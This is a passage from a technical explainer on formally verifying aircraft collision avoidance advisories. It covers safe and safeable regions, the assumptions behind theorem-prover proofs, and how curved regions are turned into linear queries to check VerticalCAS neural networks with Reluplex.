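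This formula is awkward to compute with because its "for all" quantifiers range over infinitely many moments. The *explicit* formula replaces them with ordinary inequalities, which depend on which part of the puck comes closest to the intruder. Let $t_f = (r - r_p)/r_v$ be the time when the front edge arrives and $t_b = (r + r_p)/r_v$ the time when the rear edge leaves. For a climb advisory and an initially descending ownship ($v < 0$), the cases are as follows.

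| Situation | What sets the limit | The intruder is safe if |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder is already behind the puck ($t_b < 0$) | nothing | always |
| The ownship is still descending when the rear edge leaves ($0 \le t_b < -v/a_{lo}$) | rear bottom corner | $h < v t_b + \frac{a_{lo}}{2} t_b^2 - h_p$ |
| The ownship reaches its lowest point while the puck is over the intruder's position ($t_f \le -v/a_{lo} \le t_b$) | bottom face | $h < -\frac{v^2}{2a_{lo}} - h_p$ |
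| The ownship is climbing, but below the target rate, when the front edge arrives ($-v/a_{lo} < t_f \le (v_{lo}-v)/a_{lo}$) | front bottom corner | $h < v t_f + \frac{a_{lo}}{2} t_f^2 - h_p$ |
| The ownship has reached the target rate when the front edge arrives ($t_f > (v_{lo}-v)/a_{lo}$) | front bottom corner | $h < v_{lo} t_f - \frac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a_{lo}} - h_p$ |

The published version uses distances instead of times and multiplies through by $r_v$, so it also works when the closing speed is zero. It has two more cases for targets that let the ownship keep sinking relative to the intruder, such as the target set by "Do not descend at more than 2,000 ft/min" in the full ACAS X set. In these cases, the ownship may keep descending until the puck has passed, so the rear corner always sets the limit.

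The implicit formula is better for proving things about the region, and the explicit one is better for checking a particular state. Jeannin and colleagues first tried to prove safety from the explicit formula and found it much more difficult. In principle, an algorithm could derive the explicit formula by eliminating the quantifiers from the implicit one, but it would take unreasonably long. So they constructed the cases by hand and then proved by machine that the two formulas are equivalent.

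### The theorem and what it assumes

The geometry makes the region plausible, but the pilot does not have to fly the nominal trajectory and may vary the acceleration from moment to moment. Jeannin and colleagues therefore built a model of the encounter and proved it safe with KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, summarise the theorem in one line. With $L$ for the safe region, it is

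$$(\textit{init} \land L) \rightarrow \big[\big((\textit{advisory};\ ?L \;\cup\; \textit{skip});\ \textit{acc};\ \textit{motion}\big)^{*}\big]\ \textit{nocol}.$$

The part in square brackets is a small program. At each step, the system either keeps the current advisory (*skip*) or chooses a new one, which must pass the test $?L$. The pilot then picks any acceleration that complies with the advisory (*acc*), and the aircraft move for any length of time (*motion*). The star means these steps can repeat any number of times. The brackets mean "after every possible run", and *nocol* means the intruder is outside the puck. A run may stop at any moment, so the theorem rules out an NMAC at every moment of every run.

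The safe region is a *loop invariant*, a condition that each pass through the program preserves. If the intruder is in the region now and the pilot complies for a few seconds, the intruder is still in the region calculated from the new positions and speeds. At time zero, the implicit formula requires the intruder to be outside the puck, so no NMAC occurs while the intruder stays in the region. The system can also change the advisory any number of times, provided that each new advisory is safe on its own when the pilot receives it.

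Transferring the theorem to the explicit formula originally took over 200 proof commands. The two formulas are equivalent only under basic conditions, such as a positive minimum acceleration, and KeYmaera X could not simply substitute one for the other inside the program. Prebet and Platzer's method cuts the proof to 16 commands by proving only that the conditions still hold where the substitution takes place.

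The guarantee depends on several assumptions, which Jeannin and colleagues state here and in their 2015 paper:

- The system knows the positions and velocities of both aircraft exactly.
- The intruder flies in a straight line, with constant horizontal speed and constant vertical rate.
- The ownship does not turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The pilot complies immediately, accelerating at $a_{lo}$ or more until the ownship reaches the permitted range of rates.
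- The system never issues COC.
- The intruder is in the safe region of the first advisory when the encounter begins.

They defend the straight-line assumption by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. That is reasonable for a first analysis, but the intruder may have its own collision avoidance system and manoeuvre in response.

The flat diagram for a head-on encounter also covers encounters from any other direction, as long as both aircraft fly straight. If the intruder's path relative to the ownship passes to one side, a vertical slice along that path cuts through a narrower part of the puck. A path that misses the centre by $n$ feet gives a slice with half-width $\sqrt{r_p^2 - n^2}$, which is 400 ft for a miss of 300 ft. If the path misses by more than 500 ft, no NMAC is possible. Jeannin and colleagues also proved by machine that these encounters reduce to the flat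 case.

Cleaveland and colleagues relax the assumption about the intruder's vertical motion by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. The intruder can accelerate vertically at up to $c$ and change its acceleration at any time. The formula for the region stays the same, but the ownship must now accelerate at $a_{lo} + c$. If $a_{lo}$ and $c$ are both g/4, the ownship must accelerate at g/2, twice the acceleration CL1500 normally requires.

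Their theorem is also weaker in one respect. Every response that complies with the advisory is safe in the 2016 model, whereas the game guarantees only that the ownship has some response that avoids an NMAC, and the pilot has to choose it.

These theorems all prove that being in the region is sufficient for safety, but not that it is necessary. For example, the state with the intruder far overhead is outside the region but harmless. A state that fails the test deserves a closer look, but the failure does not prove that the advisory would cause an NMAC.

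### Adding the pilot's reaction time

ACAS X designers assume that a pilot takes up to five seconds to respond to a first advisory and up to three seconds to respond to a strengthened one. Jeannin and colleagues add this delay, $\delta$, to the front of the nominal trajectory. During the delay the pilot may accelerate in any direction at up to $a_d$, so the worst case for a climb advisory is a pilot who accelerates downwards. When the pilot finally responds, the ownship's position and vertical rate have changed to

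$$r_d = r_v\,\delta,\qquad h_d = v\,\delta - \frac{a_d}{2}\delta^2,\qquad v_d = v - a_d\,\delta.$$

After the delay, the problem is the same as before, with a new starting point. The intruder is safe if it avoids the puck during the delay and $(r - r_d,\ h - h_d)$ is in the original safe region for an ownship with vertical rate $v_d$. KeYmaera X proofs cover this version too.

The limit depends heavily on the choice of $a_d$. In the earlier example, with a level ownship and a τ of 10 seconds, an immediate response gave a limit of +111 ft. If the pilot flies level for five seconds and then complies, the limit falls by 125 ft to −14 ft. The 2015 analysis used g/3 for $a_d$. A pilot who accelerates downwards at that rate for five seconds is 134 ft lower and descending at 54 ft/s when the response begins. The ownship reaches its lowest point 313 ft below its starting altitude, and the limit becomes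 −413 ft.

Few pilots would push the nose down like this for five seconds just after an instruction to climb. Jeannin and colleagues concede that their larger values, up to g/2, may be unrealistic. A certifier using the formula has to decide how badly a pilot might plausibly behave before the response begins, and in this example that choice moves the boundary by about 400 ft.

The model also uses delay to handle COC, which has no nominal trajectory because it requires no action from the pilot. It treats COC as extra waiting time, during which the ownship may accelerate freely within the same limit. COC is safe if some other advisory would still be safe after that wait plus the pilot's usual delay. If the system can issue a new advisory every second, the extra wait is one second.

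When Julian and colleagues applied the regions to VerticalCAS, they left pilot delay to future work, so their nominal trajectories begin to bend as soon as the advisory appears.

### From closing speed to τ

The region depends on the distance $r$ and the closing speed $r_v$, but VerticalCAS networks receive neither. They receive τ instead, which is enough to place the front edge of the puck, so the last two cases in the explicit formula carry over directly.

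The rear edge is harder because it reaches the intruder's position $2r_p/r_v$ seconds after the front edge, and τ does not determine that interval. For instance, τ is 10 seconds both for a head-on intruder 8,500 ft away closing at 800 ft/s and for one 550 ft away catching up at 5 ft/s. The first is within 500 ft horizontally for 1.25 seconds, and the second for more than three minutes.

Julian and colleagues take the worst case, in which the closing speed approaches zero and the two aircraft never regain horizontal separation. In terms of time, the puck becomes infinitely wide. For a climb advisory and a level intruder, the intruder is safe if

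$$h < h_n(t) - h_p \quad \text{for every } t \ge \tau.$$

The unsafe area at any real closing speed lies inside the unsafe area for this infinitely wide puck, so a proof that an advisory stays out of the larger area holds at every closing speed. A counterexample is less conclusive, because the advisory might still be safe at the speeds at which aircraft normally meet. To find out, an analyst would have to choose a realistic closing speed and check the state again with the exact formula.

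For a level intruder, the loss of precision is modest. The width of the puck makes a difference only if the ownship is still descending when the front edge arrives, because an ownship that is already climbing is lowest at the start of the interval. All the limits for τ = 10 in the example above are unchanged.

Suppose the ownship is descending at 100 ft/s, the fastest rate that VerticalCAS allows, and receives CL1500 with a τ of 6 seconds. At a closing speed of 1,000 ft/s, the puck's rear edge passes the intruder after 7 seconds, and the limit is about −603 ft. With the infinitely wide puck, the limit is −722 ft, because the puck stays over the intruder until the ownship stops descending after 12.4 seconds. The approximation therefore wrongly marks about 119 ft of altitude as unsafe.

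A climbing intruder causes a much bigger problem. If it climbs at 30 ft/s and the ownship levels off at a climb rate of 25 ft/s, the intruder gains 5 ft every second. Given unlimited time it will always catch up, so no position below the ownship is safe. But at a closing speed of 500 ft/s, the intruder is under the puck for two seconds. With a level ownship and a τ of 10 seconds, it would be safe anywhere more than 199 ft below.

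Julian and colleagues write the nominal trajectory using the ownship's vertical rate, which equals the relative vertical rate only when the intruder is in level flight. Their formula avoids this difficulty, but the regions it describes are for intruders in level flight.

Some of the lost area results from the network's inputs rather than excessive caution. The network receives the same inputs in the 800 ft/s encounter and the 5 ft/s encounter, so it gives the same advisory in both. If that advisory has to be safe in every encounter, that includes the slow one. An engineer could recover some of the area by setting a minimum closing speed, which would limit the width of the puck, but the guarantee would then exclude slow overtaking encounters. Giving the network the closing speed as another input would avoid this restriction, but it would require a larger table and make verification harder.

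### Checking networks against the region

The safe region can serve as a specification for a network. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses the region and the theorem for immediate responses to generate solver queries for the VerticalCAS networks. Because the theorem already covers the aircraft's motion, the solver only has to check that each advisory the network chooses is safe in the current state. If the check succeeds, the guarantee for the model also holds for the network, however long the encounter lasts.

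They tested the eight networks whose previous advisory is not COC, using the full range of altitudes and ownship climb rates, level intruders, and τ between 6 and 40 seconds. They ignored any COC output, as in the theorem. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, each in under half an hour, and the other six failed. For intruders that climb or descend, a partial search found violations in the two successful networks as well.

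A failure here means that the network gives at least one advisory that could lead to an NMAC if the pilot followed it to the end. But VerticalCAS recomputes its advisory every second, so it may correct such an advisory in time.

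## Safeable regions for advisories that can still be corrected

Jeannin and colleagues ran into the same problem when they showed their first results to the ACAS X designers, who found the safe region too restrictive for practical use. By design, ACAS X gives COC or a preventive advisory such as "do not climb" while there is still time, and issues a stronger one only if the threat grows. Following a gentle advisory to the end often leads to an NMAC, but the designers never meant pilots to do that.

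In run 13, for example, the intruder is 4,000 ft ahead and 600 ft above, and the aircraft are closing at 200 ft/s. The intruder is descending at 1,500 ft/min and the ownship is climbing at 1,980 ft/min. If both carry on, they pass through the same altitude while still far apart, and the ownship passes 560 ft above the intruder. The table gives "do not climb". If the pilot levels off and receives no further advisory, the two aircraft pass about 32 ft apart. However, the system has 20 seconds to change the advisory. A CL1500 advisory one second later would still put the ownship more than 250 ft above the intruder before they came within 500 ft horizontally.

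Jeannin and colleagues therefore call an advisory *safeable* if it is safe or a later advisory can still make it safe. The *safeable region* of an advisory is the set of intruder positions for which this holds, and all other positions are *unsafeable*. A safeable advisory can still be poor advice. The "do not climb" advisory above is safeable, but the ACAS X team, which had found the same behaviour in simulation, set out to change it.

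The new definition produces far fewer alarms. In run 13, the previous advisory was COC in 196 billion stored states, and in about 15 billion of these (8%) the advisory was outside its safe region when another advisory would have been safe. For safeable regions, the corresponding count over all 648 billion stored states was between 32 and 899 million (at most 0.14%), depending on the delay and acceleration assumed for the pilot.

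Some of the remaining cases look serious. In one, the intruder is 1,500 ft away with a vertical offset of 300 ft, and the aircraft are closing at only 90 ft/s. Both are descending, and the table's advisory for the ownship is to maintain its descent. The ownship is already descending at 2,000 ft/min, so the strongest descent available, 2,500 ft/min, would add too little separation, and by the time the pilot could respond to a reversal, it would be too late to climb. A climb advisory at the start would have prevented the NMAC.

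### Two extreme paths and two corrections

To find out whether a correction will work, an analyst has to know where the ownship could be when the correction arrives. The safe region for a climb advisory gives only the lowest path the ownship can take, which doesn't help if the next advisory is to descend. The upper limits mentioned earlier (g/2 and 10,000 ft/min) give the highest path.

The construction covers one decision interval, written ε, which is one second in VerticalCAS. For a climb advisory, the lower extreme is the path of a pilot who does the minimum, and the upper extreme is the path of a pilot who climbs as hard as the limits allow. If the ownship starts with vertical rate $v$ and reaches neither rate limit within the interval, the two paths end at

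$$h_L = v\varepsilon + \frac{a_{lo}}{2}\varepsilon^2,\quad v_L = v + a_{lo}\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_U = v\varepsilon + \frac{a_{up}}{2}\varepsilon^2,\quad v_U = v + a_{up}\varepsilon.$$

(The 2016 paper prints the target rate $v_{lo}$ or $v_{up}$ in place of $v$ in the two altitudes. Cleaveland and colleagues have the correct version.)

From the lower extreme, the system tries its strongest climb, which is a *strengthening* of the first advisory. From the upper extreme, it tries its strongest descent, a *reversal*. Let $h^{+}(t)$ be the lower extreme followed by the strongest climb, and $h^{-}(t)$ the upper extreme followed by the strongest descent. With a level intruder and the infinitely wide puck that Julian and colleagues use, the climb advisory is safeable if

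$$h < h^{+}(t) - h_p \ \text{ for every } t \ge \tau \qquad\text{or}\qquad h > h^{-}(t) + h_p \ \text{ for every } t \ge \tau.$$

Either condition is enough. If the strongest climb clears the intruder from the lowest and slowest starting point, it also does so from every other point a compliant pilot could have reached. The same reasoning applies to the strongest descent from the highest and fastest starting point. For a descend advisory, the construction is the same with up and down swapped.

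Suppose both aircraft are in level flight, the intruder is 150 ft above the ownship, and the system gives CL1500 when τ is 10 seconds. The limit for the safe region was +111 ft, so this state is outside it. The table shows the ownship's change in altitude after 10 seconds for several ways of continuing.

| First second | Afterwards | Ownship altitude (ft) | Vertical separation (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
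| CL1500, minimum response | CL1500 to the end | +211 | 61 |
| CL1500, minimum response | SCL1500 to the end | +216 | 66 |
| CL1500, minimum response | SCL1500 for one second, then SCL2500 | +326 | 176 |
| CL1500, minimum response | SDES1500 to the end | −170 | 320 |
| CL1500, acceleration of g/2 | SDES1500 to the end | −138 | 288 |

Continuing with CL1500 leads to an NMAC, because the ownship climbs to the intruder's altitude but not far enough past it. Reversing after one second leaves 320 ft of separation if the pilot has done the minimum and 288 ft if the pilot has climbed as hard as possible. Every other response to CL1500 gives a separation between these two, so the advisory is safeable. Strengthening the climb would also work, but only if the system increases it to 2,500 ft/min.

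The test is cautious because it fixes the correction before anyone knows how the pilot has responded. For instance, with the intruder 50 ft above and τ reduced to 5.5 seconds, a pilot who does the minimum and then climbs as strongly as possible passes only 89 ft above the intruder, and one who climbs hard and then reverses passes 78 ft below. Neither correction works for every pilot, so CL1500 is unsafeable. But a system that measured the pilot's response during the first second could reverse the advisory for the slow pilot and strengthen it for the fast one, keeping more than 100 ft of separation in both cases. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

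### From one interval to the whole encounter

Julian and colleagues claim that if the system always gives a safeable advisory when one exists, it will always avoid an intruder that starts in the safeable region. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. When the encounter begins, at least one permitted advisory is safeable.
2. Whenever at least one permitted advisory is safeable, the system gives one that is.
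3. If the pilot follows a safeable advisory for one interval, no NMAC occurs during that interval, and at the end of it some permitted advisory is safeable.

Premises 1 and 2 ensure that the first advisory is safeable. Premise 3 extends the argument to the next decision, where premise 2 applies again, and so on until the aircraft have passed without an NMAC. This induction over decisions means that a solver only has to check premise 2, which concerns a single moment. The other two premises don't mention the network.

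Premise 1 is a condition on the encounter, and no collision avoidance system can guarantee it. An intruder that the sensors detect late may already be too close. In the run 13 comparison, 11 to 14 billion of the stored states, about 2%, had no available advisory that passed the safeable test. The exception is therefore not negligible, but the 2% isn't a probability, because the stored states are unevenly spaced and many of them would rarely occur in flight.

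Jeannin and colleagues state that they had not formally proved premise 3, though it seems to follow from the definition. If CL1500 is safeable, then one second later some correction is safe even if the pilot follows it to the end. A safe advisory is also safeable, so the system has at least one acceptable choice. Their theorem is that no NMAC occurs as long as every advisory passes the test. This holds trivially for a system that runs out of passing advisories, so the theorem doesn't show that one will always be available.

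Cleaveland and colleagues closed that gap in 2022 with a machine-checked proof that a suitable next advisory always exists. However, their definition allows the next advisory to have any target rate. A level ownship that accelerates upwards at g/4 for 19 seconds gains about 1,450 ft and ends up climbing at more than 9,000 ft/min. The same aircraft following SCL2500 gains about 710 ft in that time. The theorem counts an intruder as avoidable even if only the first climb would avoid it, although VerticalCAS has no advisory for such a climb.

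The transition rules also complicate the safeable region, because they allow SCL2500 and SDES2500 only after one of the four strengthened advisories. Julian and colleagues build the region from the strongest strengthening and reversal "that VerticalCAS can issue", which could mean the strongest in the whole list or the strongest permitted at that point. They give SCL2500 and SDES2500 as examples of the safeable alternative that the network should have chosen, without saying whether the transition rules must permit that alternative.

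The two possible readings have opposite effects in different parts of the method:

- If the *correction* may be one that the rules forbid, the safeable region is too large. The system could then give an advisory that counts as correctable and find that it isn't allowed to make the correction, which would break premise 3.
- If the *alternative* may be one that the rules forbid, the check is too strict. It blames the network for giving an unsafeable advisory when every permitted advisory was unsafeable. A proof would still be valid, but some counterexamples would be impossible to remove by retraining.

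The first error is usually small. In the worked example it is zero, because SCL1500 and SCL2500 both require an acceleration of g/3, and the ownship is still below 1,500 ft/min when the system moves from one to the other. If the ownship is already climbing at 1,500 ft/min, the extra second at SCL1500 leaves it about 17 ft lower than an immediate SCL2500 would. After "do not climb", the system has to go through CL1500 first, which leaves a level ownship about 9 ft lower. Both distances are small compared with the puck, but a proof that relies on them is still wrong. An engineer could avoid the problem by computing a separate region for each advisory from the corrections that may follow it.

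### States that are unsafeable for every advisory

Premise 2 requires nothing of the system when no advisory is safeable. Julian and colleagues therefore compute the unsafeable region of each advisory and remove the intersection of these regions from the search. For CL1500, the solver checks only the states that are unsafeable for CL1500 but safeable for another advisory.

This step exempts the states in which an NMAC may be unavoidable. A usable property must do this because an engineer who found a counterexample there would have no better advisory to train the network towards. Removing these states doesn't weaken the induction, because if all three premises hold, an encounter that begins outside the removed region never enters it.

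If an encounter begins in a state where every advisory is unsafeable, the method gives no guarantee, and the network may do anything there, including steering towards the intruder. Yet an NMAC isn't certain in such a state. For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude with a τ of 4 seconds, and the previous advisory was COC. CL1500 is unsafeable, because a pilot who does the minimum in the first second gains only 76 ft even with the strongest correction afterwards. But a pilot who accelerates upwards at g/2 for all four seconds gains 129 ft and avoids the NMAC. An advisory to climb would clearly be better than COC in that state, but the method allows either.

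### The point where the climb and descend regions meet

Removing the hopeless states creates a problem at the edge of the removed region, as the example of the same two level aircraft shows. When the previous advisory is COC, the network can choose only COC, "do not climb", "do not descend", DES1500 or CL1500. The table gives the intruder altitudes, relative to the ownship, at which each of the two active advisories is unsafeable.

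| τ (s) | CL1500 unsafeable (ft) | DES1500 unsafeable (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | nowhere | nowhere |
| 5 | +18 to +87 | −87 to −18 |
| 4.57 | 0 to +97 | −97 to 0 |
| 4 | −24 to +108 | −108 to +24 |

At 5 seconds, DES1500 and CL1500 are both safeable for an intruder within 18 ft above or below the ownship, so the network can switch from one to the other anywhere in that 36 ft band. At 4.57 seconds the band shrinks to a single altitude. Only DES1500 is safeable if the intruder is even slightly above the ownship, and only CL1500 if it is slightly below. COC and the two preventive advisories are not safeable here because they lose too much time. At 4 seconds the unsafeable ranges for DES1500 and CL1500 overlap around the ownship's altitude, and the solver skips the overlap.

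To satisfy the property, the network must therefore switch at exactly 0 ft. VerticalCAS uses the τ = 6 advisory for all shorter times, so the requirement applies to the network's output at τ = 6. For other climb rates the meeting point is at a different altitude, and the network's boundary must pass exactly through each of these points. A network trained to approximate a table will be slightly off at almost all of them, and Julian and colleagues found many counterexamples at the boundary between two advisories.

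This kind of error does little harm in itself. If the network still advises CL1500 when the intruder is 3 ft above, a pilot who does the minimum the advisory requires passes 97 ft above it instead of 100 ft. By definition that is an NMAC, so the counterexample is genuine within the model. But retraining the network to remove it would probably only move the error to the other side of the boundary. Julian and colleagues conclude that the requirement is too strict and that no network will satisfy it in all situations.

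They propose a remedy called *safeable2*, the region in which at least two advisories are safeable. The solver would check the network only there, ignoring states with a single safeable advisory. In the example, at 4.57 seconds, "do not climb" becomes a second safeable advisory when the intruder is at least about 40 ft above, if the system uses only permitted corrections. Closer than that, only DES1500 is safeable, so the solver would accept any output. Because the τ = 6 advisory also has to work at slightly longer times, the network's real margin for the switch would be about 20 ft on either side. A network of this size should be able to achieve that.

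The remedy has a drawback that Julian and colleagues don't discuss. In the ignored states one good advisory exists, but the network is no longer required to give it. The induction would hold only if encounters never entered those states, but a safeable advisory guarantees just one acceptable choice at the next decision, not two. To repair the argument, an engineer would have to require each advisory to lead only to states with two safeable successors, a stronger condition with its own boundary and quite possibly its own meeting points. Julian and colleagues say they had begun to explore safeable2, but they report no test of it and leave open whether it would remove the spurious counterexamples.

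### Control invariant sets and intruders that manoeuvre

The induction requires what control engineers call a *control invariant* set of states. From every state in such a set, the controller has some action that keeps the system in the set, whatever disturbances occur within stated limits. If the set also contains no collisions, a system that starts in the set stays safe forever as long as the controller always picks such an action. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that the states with at least one safeable advisory form a control invariant set, with the pilot's choice of response as the disturbance.

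In principle, an engineer could compute the largest such set by starting with all states outside the puck and repeatedly removing those from which no advisory is certain to keep the ownship in the remaining set. The result would account for the transition rules and contain every state from which the system can guarantee safety. However, this takes a lot of computation when there are several continuous variables. The safeable construction avoids that computation by planning for a single correction that the pilot then follows to the end, so ordinary formulas describe the region. It may therefore leave out some states from which a longer plan could keep the aircraft safe.

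The definition of a control invariant set does not specify how the intruder can move. Any freedom the engineer gives the intruder becomes part of the disturbance, and more freedom makes the set smaller. If the intruder is more manoeuvrable than the ownship, there may be no useful set left. Jeannin and colleagues define their safeable regions for an intruder with no freedom to manoeuvre.

The game that Cleaveland and colleagues analyse gives it some. In their safeable model, as in the single-advisory game, the intruder may vary its vertical acceleration up to $c$ at any time. The ownship isn't told when this happens, because ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. While the ownship is working towards the target rate, it must still accelerate at $a_{lo} + c$ or more, but now also at no more than $a_{up} - c$, so that it stays within the two extreme paths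 relative to the intruder. The theorem therefore requires

$$a_{up} > a_{lo} + 2c.$$

With the usual values of g/2 for $a_{up}$ and g/4 for $a_{lo}$, $c$ must be less than g/8. An intruder that obeys a CL1500 advisory from its own collision avoidance system accelerates at g/4 or more, so the theorem does not cover it. Covering accelerations of up to g/4 would mean raising $a_{up}$, which here limits the acceleration relative to the intruder, above 3g/4. The ownship would then have to accelerate at g/2 or more, as in the single-advisory game. Alternatively, the ownship may use a smaller estimate of $c$ and revise it if the intruder exceeds it, or the two aircraft may agree on a limit. Both options allow a gentler manoeuvre but depend on detection or communication.

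Horizontal manoeuvres appear only in a simpler model, in which the ownship follows one advisory to the end. There, Cleaveland and colleagues let the intruder change the closing speed at any time to any value from zero to a maximum $v_{max}$, but not turn back. Checking constant speeds is sufficient, because the distance closed by any given moment at a varying speed equals the distance closed at some constant speed in the same range. The puck could be over the intruder at any time after $(r - r_p)/v_{max}$. This gives the same condition as the infinitely wide puck, with τ calculated at the maximum closing speed.

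The wide puck that Julian and colleagues use therefore also covers an intruder that slows down after the advisory. It doesn't cover one that speeds up, since the aircraft would meet before τ runs out. Cleaveland and colleagues leave adding horizontal manoeuvres to the safeable model for future work.

| Approach | What the intruder may do | What the ownship's pilot must do |
|---|---|---|
| Safeable regions (Jeannin and colleagues) | fly straight at constant speed and vertical rate | comply with each advisory in any way within the limits |
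| Safeable game (Cleaveland and colleagues) | vary its vertical acceleration up to $c$ | choose a compliant response that also offsets $c$ |
| Single-advisory game with horizontal manoeuvres (Cleaveland and colleagues) | vary the closing speed between 0 and $v_{max}$ without turning back | choose a compliant response and keep to the advisory |
| Control invariant set | anything within limits that the engineer sets | depends on whether the engineer treats the pilot as controller or disturbance |

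## Turning curved regions into linear queries

Reluplex, the solver that Julian and colleagues used on the VerticalCAS networks, accepts only linear constraints, but the safeable regions have curved edges because an aircraft that accelerates steadily follows a parabola. An engineer therefore has to replace each region with straight-edged pieces, chosen so that a proof about the pieces also holds for the region.

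### What the simplex method can represent

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. A linear program consists of variables, linear equations between them, and lower and upper bounds on each variable. The equations can contain $3\tau - 2h$, but not $\tau^2$ or $v_O\tau$, where $v_O$ is the ownship's vertical rate. Most applications use simplex to optimise some quantity, but Reluplex uses only the first phase of simplex, which finds a point that satisfies every constraint or shows that there is none.

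Simplex divides the variables into *basic* and *non-basic* ones, with an equation that gives the value of each basic variable in terms of the non-basic ones. The equations always hold, but some variables may be outside their bounds. If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, simplex moves it back and recalculates the basic ones. If a basic variable is out of bounds, simplex swaps it with a non-basic variable that has room to move in the direction needed (a *pivot*) and then corrects it. This may push another variable out of bounds, so the process repeats. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable has room to move in the direction needed, the constraints have no solution.

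The safeable regions don't fit this format, for two reasons. The first is that the formula for their edges is nonlinear. If the ownship's vertical rate is below the target when it receives a climb advisory, the altitude gained after $\tau$ seconds is $v_O\tau + \frac{a_{lo}}{2}\tau^2$. Both $v_O$ and $\tau$ are inputs to the network, so the formula contains a product of two variables as well as a square.

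The other reason is that the area the solver has to search for a bad COC is not *convex*. Linear constraints that must all hold together describe a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose both aircraft are in level flight, the previous advisory was COC and τ is 4 seconds. An intruder 40 ft above the ownship belongs in the search, because COC is unsafeable there and a descent would still work. An intruder 40 ft below also belongs, because a climb would work. The state halfway between them, with the intruder at the ownship's altitude, is not part of the search because every advisory is unsafeable there.

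### How Reluplex adds the ReLUs

A ReLU is not linear either, so Katz and colleagues represent each one as a pair of variables, $b$ for the value the unit receives from the previous layer and $f$ for the value it passes on. Linear equations, which simplex can handle, relate one layer's $f$ variables to the next layer's $b$ variables. The only nonlinear condition is $f = \max(0, b)$, and Reluplex allows the pairs to violate it temporarily, just as simplex allows variables to go out of bounds.

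Reluplex first brings every variable within its bounds and then changes $b$ or $f$ to repair each pair that violates the condition. If a pair has needed five repairs, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, Reluplex splits it into two linear cases: $b \ge 0$ with $f = b$, and $b \le 0$ with $f = 0$.

Most of the speed comes from calculating tighter bounds during the search. In the earlier query about whether $|x|$ can reach 0.5, each of the two neurons can output at most 0.4, so the bounds alone allow a total of 0.8 and can't rule out 0.5. Splitting just the first neuron is enough, because in each case the new bounds also fix the second neuron to one piece.

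Reluplex can also use a contradiction to identify which split caused it. If Reluplex is eight splits deep and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can undo the last three immediately. For property 3 of the ACAS Xu prototypes, the maximum depth averaged 22 nested splits on networks with 300 ReLUs. Reluplex needed about 1,240 splits per network, compared with a theoretical maximum of 2³⁰⁰ cases.

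Case splits could also handle a region that is not convex, with each convex part as a separate case, but not a curved boundary, because no finite number of straight pieces reproduces a curve exactly. Julian and colleagues therefore adjusted the regions in three ways before giving them to the solver.

### Bands of climb rate

The first adjustment removes the product $v_O\tau$. Julian and colleagues divided the ownship's range of vertical rates into 100 bands, each 2 ft/s wide. They computed one set of boundaries for each band, starting the lower extreme path at the band's lowest rate and the upper extreme path at its highest. The resulting region contains the unsafeable region for every rate in the band, and its edges depend only on τ.

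This makes the region larger than it needs to be. An ownship that starts 2 ft/s slower stays 2 ft/s slower until it reaches the target rate, so its altitude falls behind by about 2 ft for every second of acceleration. With CL1500 from level flight, this phase lasts about 3.1 seconds. For the band from 0 to 2 ft/s, the difference is

$$\frac{25^2 - 23^2}{2 \times 8.04} \approx 6\ \text{ft}.$$

The boundary for the whole band is therefore up to 6 ft too low for an ownship that is already climbing at 2 ft/s. The error grows with the time the pilot needs to comply. An ownship descending at 100 ft/s takes 15.5 seconds to reach the CL1500 rate, so the error can reach 31 ft. Halving the width of the bands would roughly halve the error and double the number of queries.

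### Chords and tangents

Within one band, each boundary is a curve in τ and $h$ made up of parabolas and straight lines. The second adjustment replaces the parabolas with line segments. A segment can be a *chord*, which joins two points on the curve, or a *tangent*, which touches it at one point. An upward-curving parabola lies below its chords and above its tangents.

Julian and colleagues used tangents or chords, whichever made the unsafeable region larger. For a level ownship with CL1500, the region has an upward-curving lower edge and a downward-curving upper edge. Tangents to both edges lie outside the region, so using them enlarges it. The search excludes the area that is unsafeable for every advisory, so this area should be made smaller instead, using chords, to leave more to search.

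The error is easy to calculate. If a chord spans Δ seconds from time $t_0$, and the curve has a constant acceleration $a$, the gap between them at time $t$ is

$$\frac{a}{2}\,(t - t_0)(t_0 + \Delta - t) \;\le\; \frac{a\Delta^2}{8}.$$

The gap is zero at both ends and largest in the middle. The tangent at the midpoint is parallel to the chord and $a\Delta^2/8$ away from it, with the parabola between them. Chords and tangents therefore have the same maximum error.

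| Segment length Δ (s) | Largest error at g/4 (ft) | Largest error at g/3 (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.4 |

The error is proportional to the square of the segment length, so halving the segments cuts it to a quarter. The 2-second segments miss a g/4 curve by 4 ft, less than the 6 ft shift from the climb-rate band. With 1-second segments, the bands account for nearly all of the total error.

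### One query written out

The third adjustment cuts the region into thin slices. Each slice has a lower and an upper limit on τ, and is bounded by one straight line below and one above. This makes the slice convex, so it can become a separate query.

As an example, take the network for "previous advisory COC" and check whether it ever gives CL1500 in one slice where it shouldn't. The ownship is climbing at 20 to 22 ft/s, and τ is between 6 and 7 seconds. Julian and colleagues don't state which intruder climb rates their queries allow, so this example uses a level intruder, which the region formulas assume. Writing $s_a$ for the network's score for advisory $a$, the query is

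$$
\begin{aligned}
&20 \le v_O \le 22, \qquad v_I = 0, \qquad 6 \le \tau \le 7,\\
&h \ge 41.67\,\tau - 147.9,\\
&h \le 313.2 - 20.9\,\tau,\\
&s_{\text{CL1500}} \ge s_a \quad \text{for } a = \text{COC, DNC, DND, DES1500},
\end{aligned}
$$

together with the network's own linear equations and its 270 ReLU conditions. At τ = 6 the slice covers intruders between about 102 and 188 ft above the ownship, and at τ = 7 between about 144 and 167 ft.

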